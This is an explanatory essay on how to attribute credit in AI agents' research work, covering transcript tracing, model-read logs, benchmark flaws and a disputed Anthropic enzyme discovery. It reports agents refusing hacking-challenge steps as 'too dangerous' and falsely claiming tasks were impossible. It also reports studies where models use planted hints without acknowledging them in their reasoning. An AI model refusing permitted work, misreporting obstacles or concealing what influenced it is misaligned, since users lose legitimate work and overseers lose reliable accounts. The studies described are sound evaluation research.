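A reader can trace the idea to the web page by searching the transcript for other wordings, such as "sunset" or "time of night." Searching only for "hours" finds nothing before step 371, which makes the idea look like the agent's. The search query at step 349 doesn't mention time, so the page introduced the idea. If the subagent had searched for "do owls call more at dusk," the idea would have come before the page, and the page would only have confirmed it.

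The page therefore supplied the principle, and the ecologist supplied the visit times without hinting that they mattered. The agent saw that the principle applied to these counts and tested it. A human researcher who did the same would deserve credit for the analysis and would cite the page.

Crediting an idea to whoever states it first can still credit the wrong party. Suppose the agent asks, "Is there anything unusual about the volunteers' visits?" and the ecologist replies that the volunteers always come at dusk. She states the idea first, but the agent's question prompted it. *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (2026) describes COTRACE, a tool that handles such cases by separating direct contributions, in which someone states a requirement, from indirect ones, in which someone leads the other party to state it.

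For a long collaboration, *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* proposes a "correction ledger," a list of every message that changed the next technical step, the scope of the work or the conditions for accepting a result. The ledger counts corrections from human to AI and from AI to human, and gives two totals if some items are borderline. The proposal deliberately omits an overall "AI share" because a conceptual correction and thousands of lines of generated code have no common unit. The paper works through a small mathematical example but doesn't produce a ledger for it, so it offers no evidence on how consistently two readers would fill one in.

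When a person and a model have revised the same argument dozens of times, their work can be too intertwined to trace every contribution to one of them. *From Formulation to Articulation* suggests describing their overall roles in the paper they produced and singling out only the decisive contributions that someone can still distinguish.

### Logs too long for a person to read

One person could trace the owl idea in an hour or so. But *From Solvers to Research* cites an OpenAI project on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, in which about 10,000 agents worked at the same time and exchanged 2.7 million messages. At ten seconds per message, reading them all would take 7,500 hours. Evaluators therefore have models do much of the reading. Kirgis and colleagues recommend four steps, which apply to questions of credit as follows:

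1. Define the question. "Did the agent do this itself?" is too vague for different readers to answer consistently. "Does any operator message before step 371 mention the time of day?" has a clear answer.
2. Check that the record contains what the question requires. For a question about credit, this includes the full instructions and every human message.
3. Write a rubric, a set of rules for applying each label, and compare the model's labels with those of human readers. The people should label passages that nobody used to write the rubric.
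4. Relate the labels to the outcome, starting with how often each label occurs in successful and failed runs.

Which mistakes matter also depends on the question. An evaluator can show that an operator supplied an idea with one confirmed message, but needs a search that misses almost nothing to claim that no operator did.

For the fourth step, suppose an agent opened a page containing the answer in 40 of 100 runs. It succeeded in 30 of those 40 runs (75%) but only 15 of the other 60 (25%), a risk ratio of 3. Lookup probably explains many of the successes, but the ratio doesn't prove it, because easier problems may also have more pages about them. Proving it would take an experiment, such as blocking the page. If nearly all the lookups had occurred in failed runs, they could not have inflated the score much.

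*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) shows why people should read some transcripts before writing a rubric. The team's agents had done unexpectedly badly on a set of hacking challenges, and a few transcripts showed them refusing steps as "too dangerous." A search for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry" found some refusals but missed others. The team then had a model sort whole transcripts into four categories, from no refusal to persistent refusal, and 99% of its labels matched a researcher's.

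While checking the labels, the team noticed that some agents had given up and claimed the task was impossible, so it widened its definition of indirect refusal. It then tested the new definition on the same transcripts, which can make a rubric look better than it is.

Dubois and colleagues also recommend making the model quote the passage behind each label, because models sometimes report content that isn't there. They advise splitting long transcripts into pieces, since models tend to overlook things in the middle. Splitting makes ideas harder to trace, because the web page an idea came from and the script that uses it may end up in different pieces. One solution is to have the model list every possible mention of the idea in each piece and have a person compare the lists.

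### Why rare events produce false alarms

Suppose that outside help entered a run at 10 of its 10,000 steps. A model finds 9 of the 10 and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, which is about 100 steps. Of the 109 steps it flags, only 9, or 8%, are real. If outside help had entered at one step in ten, 91% of the flags would have been right, even though the model is no better at reading. In general, if b is the share of steps that are real cases, r the share of real cases the model finds (its recall) and f the share of other steps it wrongly flags, then:

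share of flags that are right (precision) = b × r / [b × r + (1 − b) × f]

A person can read 109 passages in an afternoon, so the false alarms do little harm unless someone reports the number of flags as a finding. The step the model missed is more worrying, because it may contain the idea that decided the result.

Randomly checking unflagged steps is a poor way to find outside help that the model missed. If a person reads 300 unflagged steps and finds none, the true rate among unflagged steps is probably below 1%, but in a log with 10,000 such steps, that could still mean almost 100 missed cases. Planting known examples in the log and counting how many the model misses takes less work. Dubois and colleagues also suggest starting with a broad search and having people review the flagged passages. For example, a search for agents that looked up the answer could flag all internet use.

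### When the log shows that an agent deserved more credit

Kirgis and colleagues found flaws in 25 of the 50 tasks in τ-bench Airline, a customer-service test in which an agent talks to a simulated passenger, looks up bookings and has to follow the airline's policies. Using results from 13 agents, the team looked for tasks that almost no agent solved and on which the more capable agents did relatively worse, since both patterns suggest a faulty task. Two models then read transcripts of failed runs, along with the policy and the expected answer, and judged whether the agent or the test was at fault. Finally, the team checked every task by hand.

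Nine of the flawed tasks had an expected answer that conflicted with the airline's policy. Eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database, tools or grading. In one of these, the tool for upgrading a passenger's cabin changed only the price.

Removing the flawed tasks, which made up half of the total, raised the average rate of succeeding in all five attempts from 20.8% to 40.0%. The rate on the flawed tasks was therefore only about 1.6%. Someone who saw only the original score would have blamed the agents for failures that flaws in the test made almost unavoidable.

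The method may exaggerate the rise. The team used low success rates to find suspect tasks, and the models examined only failures. Both choices make it easier to notice faults that wrongly fail an agent than faults that wrongly pass one, and dropping any hard task raises the average. Researchers at Amazon who checked the same test flagged 24 tasks, 20 of which were among the team's 25. The exact score therefore depends on who judges the tasks, but both groups found about half the tasks faulty.

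### Whether model readers only move the problem up a level

It may seem odd to trust a model's reading of a million-word transcript if we can't trust an automatic grade. Someone would have to check the reading, and that check would need checking too. The reading also costs money that could pay for more runs.

Kirgis and colleagues raise this objection and reply that looking for one behavior in a limited stretch of text is far easier than acting coherently over thousands of steps, so a model that is unreliable as an agent can still read logs competently. They add that reading a log a few times costs less than producing new ones. They claim only that log analysis provides valuable evidence at a reasonable price, not that it solves evaluation.

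Their results on τ-bench give this reply some support:

| Reader | Tasks flagged | Also flawed according to the team | Flawed tasks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35 | 23 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33 | 24 | 1 |
| Amazon's researchers | 24 | 20 | 5 |

The models missed very little but raised many false alarms. Requiring them to agree would barely have helped, because both flagged the same 29 tasks, seven of which the team considered sound. The team also made its judgments after the models had flagged tasks, which may have brought its labels closer to the models'.

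So models can work well as a first filter, and the regress stops with the people who check what they flag. This reply is less convincing for tracing ideas, because an idea's source and its use may be thousands of steps apart. Kapoor and colleagues warn that a long run's transcript can reach hundreds of millions of tokens (word fragments), and that no single analysis is sure to find everything important. They published their logs so that others could look for anything they had missed.

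### What reasoning text leaves out

Experiments with planted hints show that an agent's reasoning text, often called its chain of thought, does not record everything that influenced it. The best-known experiment is in Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Chen and colleagues, which Young's *Lie to Me* (2026) describes and partly replicates. Chen and colleagues added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions. When a hint influenced the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

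Young ran 12 open-weight models on 498 questions, once without a hint and once with each of six hints pointing to the same wrong answer. One hint claimed that a Stanford professor favored that answer. Young counted a hint as influential if the model switched to the wrong answer, which happened 10,276 times in 41,832 runs. Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the model's reasoning acknowledged the hint in 70% of these cases, ranging from 40% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 90% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

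DeepSeek-R1 scored 75%, almost double its earlier figure. But Young's hints were more explicit, the judge accepted a broader range of statements as acknowledgment, and the provider may have updated the model, so the increase doesn't show that R1 had become more open about its reasons. Young's second method counted certain keywords as acknowledgment. On the same answers, it raised R1's rate to 95% and Qwen3.5-27B's from 68% to 99%. Any single percentage therefore depends heavily on what counts as an acknowledgment.

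How often a model acknowledges a hint also depends on the kind of hint. In Young's experiment, models acknowledged 79% of influential hints presented as coming from a stolen answer key, but only 36% of those presented as the model's own earlier answer. Young also cites a logic-puzzle experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 95% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Logic puzzles are very different from research, but operators mostly give hints to help, so an agent could easily use one without mentioning it.

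Agents also take ideas from web pages and files, and reasoning text seems to be an even poorer record of these. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies*, gave 15 open-weight models information about a user's preferences, such as a political leaning, using the same words either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call. For answers that matched the preference, they checked whether the reasoning stated a decision to tailor the answer. All 15 models stated this less often when the information came through a tool, by 8 to 77 percentage points. Asking the models to name their sources narrowed the gap for only seven of them, and telling them that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably help.

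Preferences differ from research ideas, and the models had not chosen to make the tool call. Still, anyone tracing an idea should compare it with every page the agent opened before the idea appeared, including pages it never mentions in its reasoning.

Training can lead a model to use hints without mentioning them. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes a model trained on arithmetic with hints that were correct 75% of the time. As training continued, the model increasingly followed wrong hints but seldom mentioned them. Four changes to the training made it mention them much more often, so language models don't inevitably leave out this information.

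*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found that models also give misleading reasons when nobody has planted a hint. For example, a model may answer yes to both "Is X greater than Y?" and "Is Y greater than X?" *Would this change your answer?* (2026) adds cases in which the reasoning omits important parts of a decision.

Long research tasks may be less prone to this. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that reasoning text tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task. A model can answer a multiple-choice question without writing anything down, but it would struggle to complete a fifty-step proof that way. But the paper also cites evidence that models can keep writing long after they have settled on an answer, so even a detailed argument may come after the decision it appears to explain.

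If the reasoning text mentions a web page or message, that is a useful lead, but the agent may also have used one without mentioning it. The best way to find out is to replay the run without the page or message, starting just before it appeared. Researchers with access to the model's internal state can also look for signs there. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) cites work by Mirtaheri and Belkin, who used internal measurements taken before the model wrote any reasoning to predict whether it would use a hint. Their predictions were as good as those of a second model that read the full reasoning.

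Outsiders usually can't take such measurements on closed models or even read the full reasoning, because these systems hide the raw text, as *Capable yet Parsimonious* (2026) notes. Some providers supply a summary, but it may omit the line that names a source. The final answer is also a poor substitute for the full reasoning. In a rough keyword count, Young found that about 88% of reasoning texts mentioned the hint, but only 29% of final answers did. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%.

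Someone who cannot see the agent's reasoning can still use its tool calls, drafts and file changes to find out what it opened and tried. The provider can also let an independent reader examine the hidden reasoning, as with other confidential logs.

### Remembering an answer or working it out

An agent that writes a correct proof without opening any sources may have derived it or remembered it from its training data, and the transcript can look the same either way. False starts make derivation more likely but don't prove it, because a model can remember the key step and still struggle with the details.

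A literature search can show whether there was a published solution that the model might have remembered. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* reports that in January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro produced proofs of several Erdős problems, some of which already had published solutions. Problem 397 was the same as a question from China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad. The model could have seen a solution in training, but the match doesn't prove that it used one.

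Often the search finds a closely related result instead. Problem 728 is, roughly, about how large a certain gap can be if one product of factorials divides another. GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, produced a formal proof. Sothanaphan (2026), in *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728*, calls this the first Erdős problem that people regard as fully resolved by an AI system on its own. The proof works by counting how many digits carry when a number is doubled, an approach the mathematician Carl Pomerance had already used on a similar question. Sothanaphan notes that Pomerance considered a fixed distance from the number, while the new proof handles a range that grows with the number and a more complicated divisor.

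A comparison like this is more useful than calling the result "new" or "known," because it separates what the model could have remembered from what it must have added. An expert who knew the method could probably have produced the added part, since Pomerance extended the earlier work and got similar results after an early version of Sothanaphan's account was complete. The search can't show whether the model drew on Pomerance's paper or arrived at the approach independently.

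Researchers can measure at least part of an agent's own contribution by changing what it can look up. Yao, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *OpenFrontiers*, collected 110 mathematical problems that were still open at the start of 2026 and have since been solved. They tested seven agents on 40 of these and accepted only proofs that passed two independent Lean checkers. Without outside sources, the agents each solved between zero and seven problems. With the live web, the best agent solved 27, but nearly all the successes with web access came after an agent fetched the published solution. A reader would see this immediately in the agents' transcripts, but not in a list of solved problems.

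A model without web access can't look up a solution, but it may remember one from training. Choosing problems solved after its training data ends reduces that risk, but may not remove it if an AI system found the solution, because a newer model from the same company may descend from that system. Yao and colleagues therefore exclude such problems separately for each model they test. For 55 of their 110 problems, the published solution credits an AI system with the key mathematics.

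The low scores without web access don't show the limit of what models can do. The agents had a standard budget and tended to give up on hard problems before using it up, and AI systems had already contributed the main ideas for half of the full collection.

Unpublished questions, like those in First Proof and the shadow evaluations, are the best protection against an agent looking up or remembering the answer, though it may still know a closely related result. An evaluator who has no unpublished question can alter a known one so that the published answer becomes wrong. An agent that gives the published answer anyway is probably remembering it, while one that adapts its answer has shown it can do more than repeat what was published.

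### What happened outside the run

A transcript starts with the first instruction, so it leaves out the operator's earlier conversations, discarded runs and the history of the scaffold. It may contain a standing instruction word for word without showing that someone wrote it after watching an earlier agent fail on the same problem.

Only the people involved can fill some of the gaps in a transcript, so an evaluator should interview them. Specific questions work better than asking how autonomous the agent was. For example, the evaluator can ask what they believed the answer was when they wrote the prompt, which earlier runs they read, and which instructions they changed afterwards and why.

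People can misjudge their own part in work done with an AI. *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* reports a small study in which ten participants saw an analysis of who had contributed what, and it changed how they saw both their own contributions and the AI's. An interviewer should therefore record the operator's account before showing them the log, then compare it with dated evidence such as prompt drafts, emails and old versions of the scaffold. If the operator's account of a rule in the scaffold conflicts with the files, the evaluator can run the agent again without that rule.

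People who agree on who did each step may still disagree about credit. *When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026) argues that a trace can't determine whether an AI's contribution should reduce someone's professional credit, or who is responsible if a judgment shaped by AI causes harm. In the traced owl run, the ecologist chose the question and supplied the data, the web page provided the principle, and the agent did the rest. Whether she counts as the discoverer depends on what her field expects a discoverer to do.

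## Judging a published claim from outside: the Claude enzyme discovery

An outside reader seldom gets a full log or a chance to interview the operator. Usually there is only an announcement, perhaps a paper, and some press coverage. The reader can still work out which parts of a claim have support by asking these questions in order:

1. Who chose the problem?
2. What did the prompt say, including any standing instructions and attached files?
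3. What happened during the run, and did anyone step in?
4. How many runs were there, including pilots and abandoned ones?
5. Who picked the result, and out of how many?
6. Who verified it, and which parts did they verify?
7. Who could already have known the answer, and could it have reached the agent?
8. What did the developer release that an outsider can check?

The enzyme system that Anthropic announced in September 2026 is a good test case. A specialist disputes the company's account, and both could be telling the truth.

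### The announcement and the objection

Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) introduced the company's new biology laboratory and its first result. Anthropic said Claude made the discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists." The enzymes are reverse transcriptases, which copy RNA into DNA. CRISPR, the bacterial defense system behind modern gene editing, stores its RNA guides in an array of repeated DNA. The new enzymes sit next to a similar-looking array.

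Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues reported the discovery in a preprint, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*. Constantin (2026) draws on it in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* to describe how the search ran. The team wrote one research brief, asking for new reverse transcriptase systems in a database of 1.9 billion clusters of similar proteins. Agents running Claude Mythos 5 then worked for 21.5 hours without human input, in 949 sessions. One agent planned and carried out each task, a second reviewed it, and agents could open new tasks. They collected about 200,000 clusters of reverse transcriptases, scored 3,564 families of possible partner genes and filed 19 reports for people to review.

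The discovery came from a side investigation, in which an agent was reading the raw DNA beside an unusual enzyme from a phage, a virus that infects bacteria. The agent wrote that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye." It counted the repeats, compared them with known systems, searched the literature and filed a report. The team named the enzyme family ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases. Anthropic's scientists then did the laboratory work and found that the array of repeats produces a set of distinct short RNAs.

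The credit given to Claude changed as the news spread. *Anthropic Says Claude AI Helped Discover Novel Enzyme System* (2026), a Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle, described Claude as a helper. *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System* (Bassi, 2026), in Smithsonian magazine, said the AI made the discovery "mostly on its own." Both articles describe the same run, so a reader should start from the preprint's details instead of a headline.

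Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, objected. He told CNN that ART was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude, according to Hunt (2026), *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. Mestre did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team could not access them. The New York Times reported this exchange in an article that The Irish Times also ran, as *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

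The eight questions sort this out as follows:

| Question | Known | To find out | What would decide it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the problem? | Anthropic's scientists chose the enzyme family | Whether they already suspected something like ART | Planning notes from before the run |
| What did the prompt say? | It asked for new reverse transcriptase systems in one database | Whether it pointed to phages, neighboring DNA or repeats | The full brief and standing instructions, with earlier drafts |
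| What happened during the run? | No human input for 21.5 hours, by Anthropic's account | What led the agent to that stretch of DNA | Complete logs of that session and the tasks leading to it |
| How many runs? | One campaign of 949 sessions | Pilots, and campaigns on other enzymes | A numbered list of every campaign |
| Who picked the result? | Agents filed 19 reports and people reviewed them | Why ART, and what became of the other 18 | All 19 reports, with the reviewers' notes |
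| Who verified it? | Anthropic's scientists, partly with published data | What the system does | Experiments by another laboratory |
| Who could have known? | Mestre says the Copenhagen team did | Whether its work reached the model or Anthropic's staff | Dated Copenhagen files, training records and access records |
| What did Anthropic release? | A post and a preprint that cites session transcripts | Whether outsiders can trace the idea from brief to report | An unedited archive of the campaign |

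### Guidance before the run

Even if nobody touched the run for 21.5 hours, people could have guided it beforehand. Yoon and colleagues write that they chose reverse transcriptases as a test case, which was an informed choice. They explain that in bacteria these enzymes often work with a partner protein and with RNAs whose genes lie next to the enzyme's own. A specialist who knows this will look at the neighboring DNA.

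The agents looked there too, and the idea could have come from the brief, the scaffold or the model's general knowledge of biology. If the brief told agents to inspect the DNA on both sides of each enzyme for unusual features, the agent that found the repeats was following an instruction, but if it asked only for new systems, the agent decided for itself where to look.

Whether the brief mentioned repeats also matters for the preprint's main argument. Ordinary software for searching DNA databases sorts its finds by features someone defined in advance, so it misses anything else. Experts therefore still read the results, and they can't keep up with databases that double every four years. Yoon and colleagues wanted to know whether language models could detect such anomalies themselves. If the brief had mentioned repeats, the agents would still have saved experts a great deal of reading, but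 they would not have detected something unanticipated.

Guidance can also come from training. According to Anthropic, the same team trains Claude in biology and carries out the laboratory's experiments. A model that specialists have trained to search genomes may need no hints in its prompt. That skill counts as the model's own capability because the model can use it in later searches. It would be different if the training exercises had included reverse transcriptases beside repeat arrays, because the team would then have nearly taught the model the answer. A description of the training tasks would show whether they did.

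Anthropic also writes that in its new way of working, agents "collaborate with humans in every step of the process." This describes the laboratory's whole approach, including experiments, so it doesn't contradict the phrase "only high-level direction," which describes the ART result.

After Mestre objected, Anthropic modified the post on 7 October and again on 28 October. Both times it kept the opening's main claim about autonomy, that Claude worked "with only high-level direction from our scientists". A modification date doesn't show whether the layout or the text changed, but readers can compare saved copies line by line to find out what else is different.

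### Who noticed the repeats

The evidence is better for what happened during the run. Yoon and colleagues cite session transcripts in which Claude examined the DNA directly and recognized the unusual repeats. They also found signals inside Mythos 5 that respond to repeated DNA, and they attribute the behavior to those signals. This internal evidence is valuable because an agent's reasoning text can leave out what influenced it. Together, the transcripts and the signals make it likely that the model, rather than a person or a conventional program, spotted the pattern.

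They are weaker evidence about why the agent treated the pattern as important, because the signals would presumably respond to repeats whether or not the model had been exposed to something like ART before.

A fairly cheap experiment could help show whether Mythos 5 needed a leak to find the array. Anthropic could give an agent the stretch of DNA that contains the array, mixed in with ordinary stretches, and count how often it flags the array under neutral instructions. It could then repeat the test with an older Claude model, trained before the Copenhagen team shared its work. If the older model also flags the array, a leak isn't needed to explain how Mythos 5 found it. If only Mythos 5 flags it, the result is ambiguous, because Mythos 5 may just be better at reading DNA.

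### Choosing among 19 reports

People reviewed the 19 reports, and Anthropic announced one discovery. A single announced success doesn't reveal how reliable the agents are.

The preprint lists ART "among the top candidates." The agents showed some scientific judgment if they ranked it near the top and people followed their ranking, but the judgment was the reviewer's if a reviewer picked it out because it resembled CRISPR. Reviewers' notes would show which happened, provided they record the agents' original ranking.

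The other 18 reports could raise or lower the credit the agents deserve. If most of them turn out to describe known systems or errors in the data, ART was a lucky find among many misses. If most are promising leads that nobody has had time to test, ART is a typical product of the system, and the announcement understates what the system can do.

The number of campaigns raises the same issue on a larger scale. Anthropic describes the work as coming from one of the laboratory's first research programs, and the group had existed since the spring. The group may therefore have searched other enzyme families without announcing the results.

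### Whether the Copenhagen work could have reached Claude

Mestre is well placed to recognize such a system. *UG/Abi*, by Mestre, Gao and colleagues, surveyed a highly diverse family of bacterial reverse transcriptases associated with defense against viruses. The survey shows long experience with these enzymes, but not that anyone in Copenhagen had found ART.

The date and form of the earlier finding are unclear. *Un biólogo español también sospecha que la IA le ha robado* (Martínez Ron, 2026) reports Mestre's claim to have described the system in 2022, while CNN refers to unpublished work. Both could be right if the description was in an internal document. But if the description was public, the agents could have found it in their literature search, or Mythos 5 could have been trained on it, without anyone at Anthropic reading a private conversation.

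Even if the work stayed private, it could still have reached Claude if Anthropic trained the model on the team's conversations or if its staff read them. The company denies both. Like Google's reply to Penadés about the superbug hypothesis, the denial covers only some of the possible sources. Outsiders also have only Anthropic's word for it, although an independent auditor could check the training data and access records.

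The Copenhagen team could test whether Mythos 5 was trained on the team's unpublished notes. Such notes usually contain arbitrary details, like a nickname for an enzyme or the numbering of a group of sequences. If the model could reproduce these without web access, it was almost certainly trained on the notes. If it couldn't, training exposure would be less likely but still possible, since a model can learn an idea without memorizing the details around it.

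Mestre's preferred explanation is that, without any leak, a specialist at Anthropic who suspected such systems existed could have written a brief that led the agents toward them. Dated drafts of the brief would show whether this happened.

Two groups may also have found the same thing independently. The repeats are visible to anyone who reads the right stretch of DNA, and specialists in one enzyme family tend to search similar databases. The agent's recorded steps, from the raw sequence to the literature search, adequately explain how it could have found ART by itself. That makes independent discovery the simplest explanation for now, but the evidence for it comes from the company whose claim is in dispute.

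### New, unaided and correct

Critics and supporters have often argued about three separate questions at once. One is whether ART was new. If the Copenhagen team had already found it but not published it, Anthropic was only the first to announce it. Settling this would require comparing the team's dated sequences with the enzymes in the preprint, since two groups can describe similar arrays beside different enzymes.

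Novelty matters less for judging the agents. An agent that finds a result already recorded in a private notebook it couldn't access has shown the same ability as one that finds the result first. Judging the agent's ability depends on whether the answer was in anything it could reach, including its training data.

Whether the agents found ART unaided depends on the stage of the work. The transcripts support the claim that an agent noticed the array without help during the run. But people chose the enzyme family, wrote the brief and reviewed the reports, and the public evidence doesn't show how much those steps narrowed the search.

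Some parts of the claim are better supported than others. The arrays each hold 3 to 21 copies of the repeat, and anyone with access to the sequences can check that they exist. There is also good evidence that phages use them. Besides the laboratory tests, Constantin reports published data on a *Staphylococcus* phage showing that these short RNAs made up as much as 8% of all the phage's RNA 15 minutes after infection. But the team has not yet shown that the enzyme is active or that it acts on these RNAs, so calling ART a "system" is partly a hypothesis about how its parts work together. If the Copenhagen team did find the same pattern independently, that would strengthen the case that ART is real but weaken the claim that it was new.

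Some biologists objected that none of this amounts to a discovery. *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review article, describes a viral post in which one biologist argued that finding an odd cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what the system does. The chief executive of the drugmaker Eli Lilly endorsed the post. Anthropic's post contains a partial answer, which is that scientists first noticed CRISPR as an unusual repeat in bacterial DNA. But CRISPR became important only after scientists worked out its function, and Anthropic still described ART's function as unknown on 28 October.

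The CRISPR pioneer Feng Zhang, of MIT, took a more favorable view after reviewing the material. *AI智能体自主发现未知酶系统* (Zhang Mengran, 2026) reports that he considered it an exciting example of AI agents contributing to a biological discovery and thought such arrays deserved closer study. Feng Zhang also co-authored the earlier survey with Mestre, which shows how small this field is. It may be difficult to find reviewers who know the enzymes but have no connection to either side.

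"Contributing to" fits the evidence better than "autonomously discovering." The public record supports the claim that, after specialists had chosen an enzyme family and written a brief, agents searched the family in less than a day and noticed an unusual array that people then confirmed was active. That is impressive because experts would take far longer to read so much DNA. Other evidence would be needed to claim that the agents can decide which enzymes are worth searching or work out what an unknown system does.

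### A campaign that is easier to check

A month earlier, Anthropic had published a biology result that outsiders can judge much more easily. *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.8 designed minibinders, small proteins that bind to a target protein. Many drugs work by binding to a target, so designing a binder is an early step in developing a drug. Anthropic released the prompts and data, and two outside companies, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, made and tested the proteins.

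People chose the problem here too. Anthropic picked 16 targets that protein designers commonly use as tests, so the campaign provides no evidence about whether Claude can choose research questions. The prompt was roughly 30,000 tokens long. Because it is public, a protein engineer can read it and judge how much of the strategy came from people. The appropriate claim is that Claude can carry out a design campaign from a detailed guide, which is narrower than the claim that it can design binders from a one-line request.

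Anthropic gave no scientific, technical or operational guidance after the start. Staff approved requests such as network access and kept the infrastructure running. In one setup, Claude worked on many targets at once for 48 hours, with up to 12,500 H100 chip-hours. In another, each target got its own 24-hour session with up to 2,500 chip-hours. Claude also had connectors to Slack and Gmail. Reviewers should check the logs for whether it read messages there, because a colleague's old advice could reach it without anyone typing it into the session.

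The reporting leaves little room for people to select only the best designs, because Anthropic asked Claude for 30 designs per target and counted the failures along with the successes. Of 1,320 designs, 354 (26.8%) bound their targets, compared with 10–15% in typical campaigns. Claude succeeded on 14 of 15 targets, and none of its 90 designs for the other, maltose-binding protein, had confirmed binding. Anthropic excluded a sixteenth target because its molecules clumped together and gave inconclusive measurements, and Adaptyv gives the same explanation. An outsider should still ask how many earlier campaigns shaped the 30,000-token prompt.

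Adaptyv measured binding in duplicate at five concentrations, without knowing which Claude model had designed which protein. This blinding protects the comparison between the two models, but it didn't hide that all the designs came from Claude. Adaptyv also sells laboratory testing to users of AI agents, so it benefits from a good result. But other laboratories can make the same proteins from the released sequences and repeat the measurements.

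Claude could have already known some binders, since researchers have published them for many of these targets. Anthropic required it to check that its designs were original, and added two targets from recent competitions to reduce the risk of recall. For one of these, the enzyme 15-PGDH, Claude's best design bound about 50 times more tightly than the best earlier one that Adaptyv lists (33.4 nanomolar against 1,700, where lower is tighter), an improvement that copying the earlier design can't explain. For the other targets, anyone can search the released sequences for close relatives of known binders.

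The comparison with people is harder to interpret. In Mythos Preview's single-target session, 40% of the designs bound to a protein called RBX1, compared with 3.7% in Adaptyv's competition. The entrants may have had far less computing power, so skill alone may not explain the gap.

The enzyme case differs partly because of the task. A laboratory can measure whether a protein binds, but there is no standard test of whether an odd stretch of DNA was worth noticing or who deserves credit for noticing it. An equally useful release for the enzyme search would include the full brief, all 19 reports and the complete sessions, and a specialist from outside Anthropic would compare the Copenhagen team's dated files with the ART sequences.
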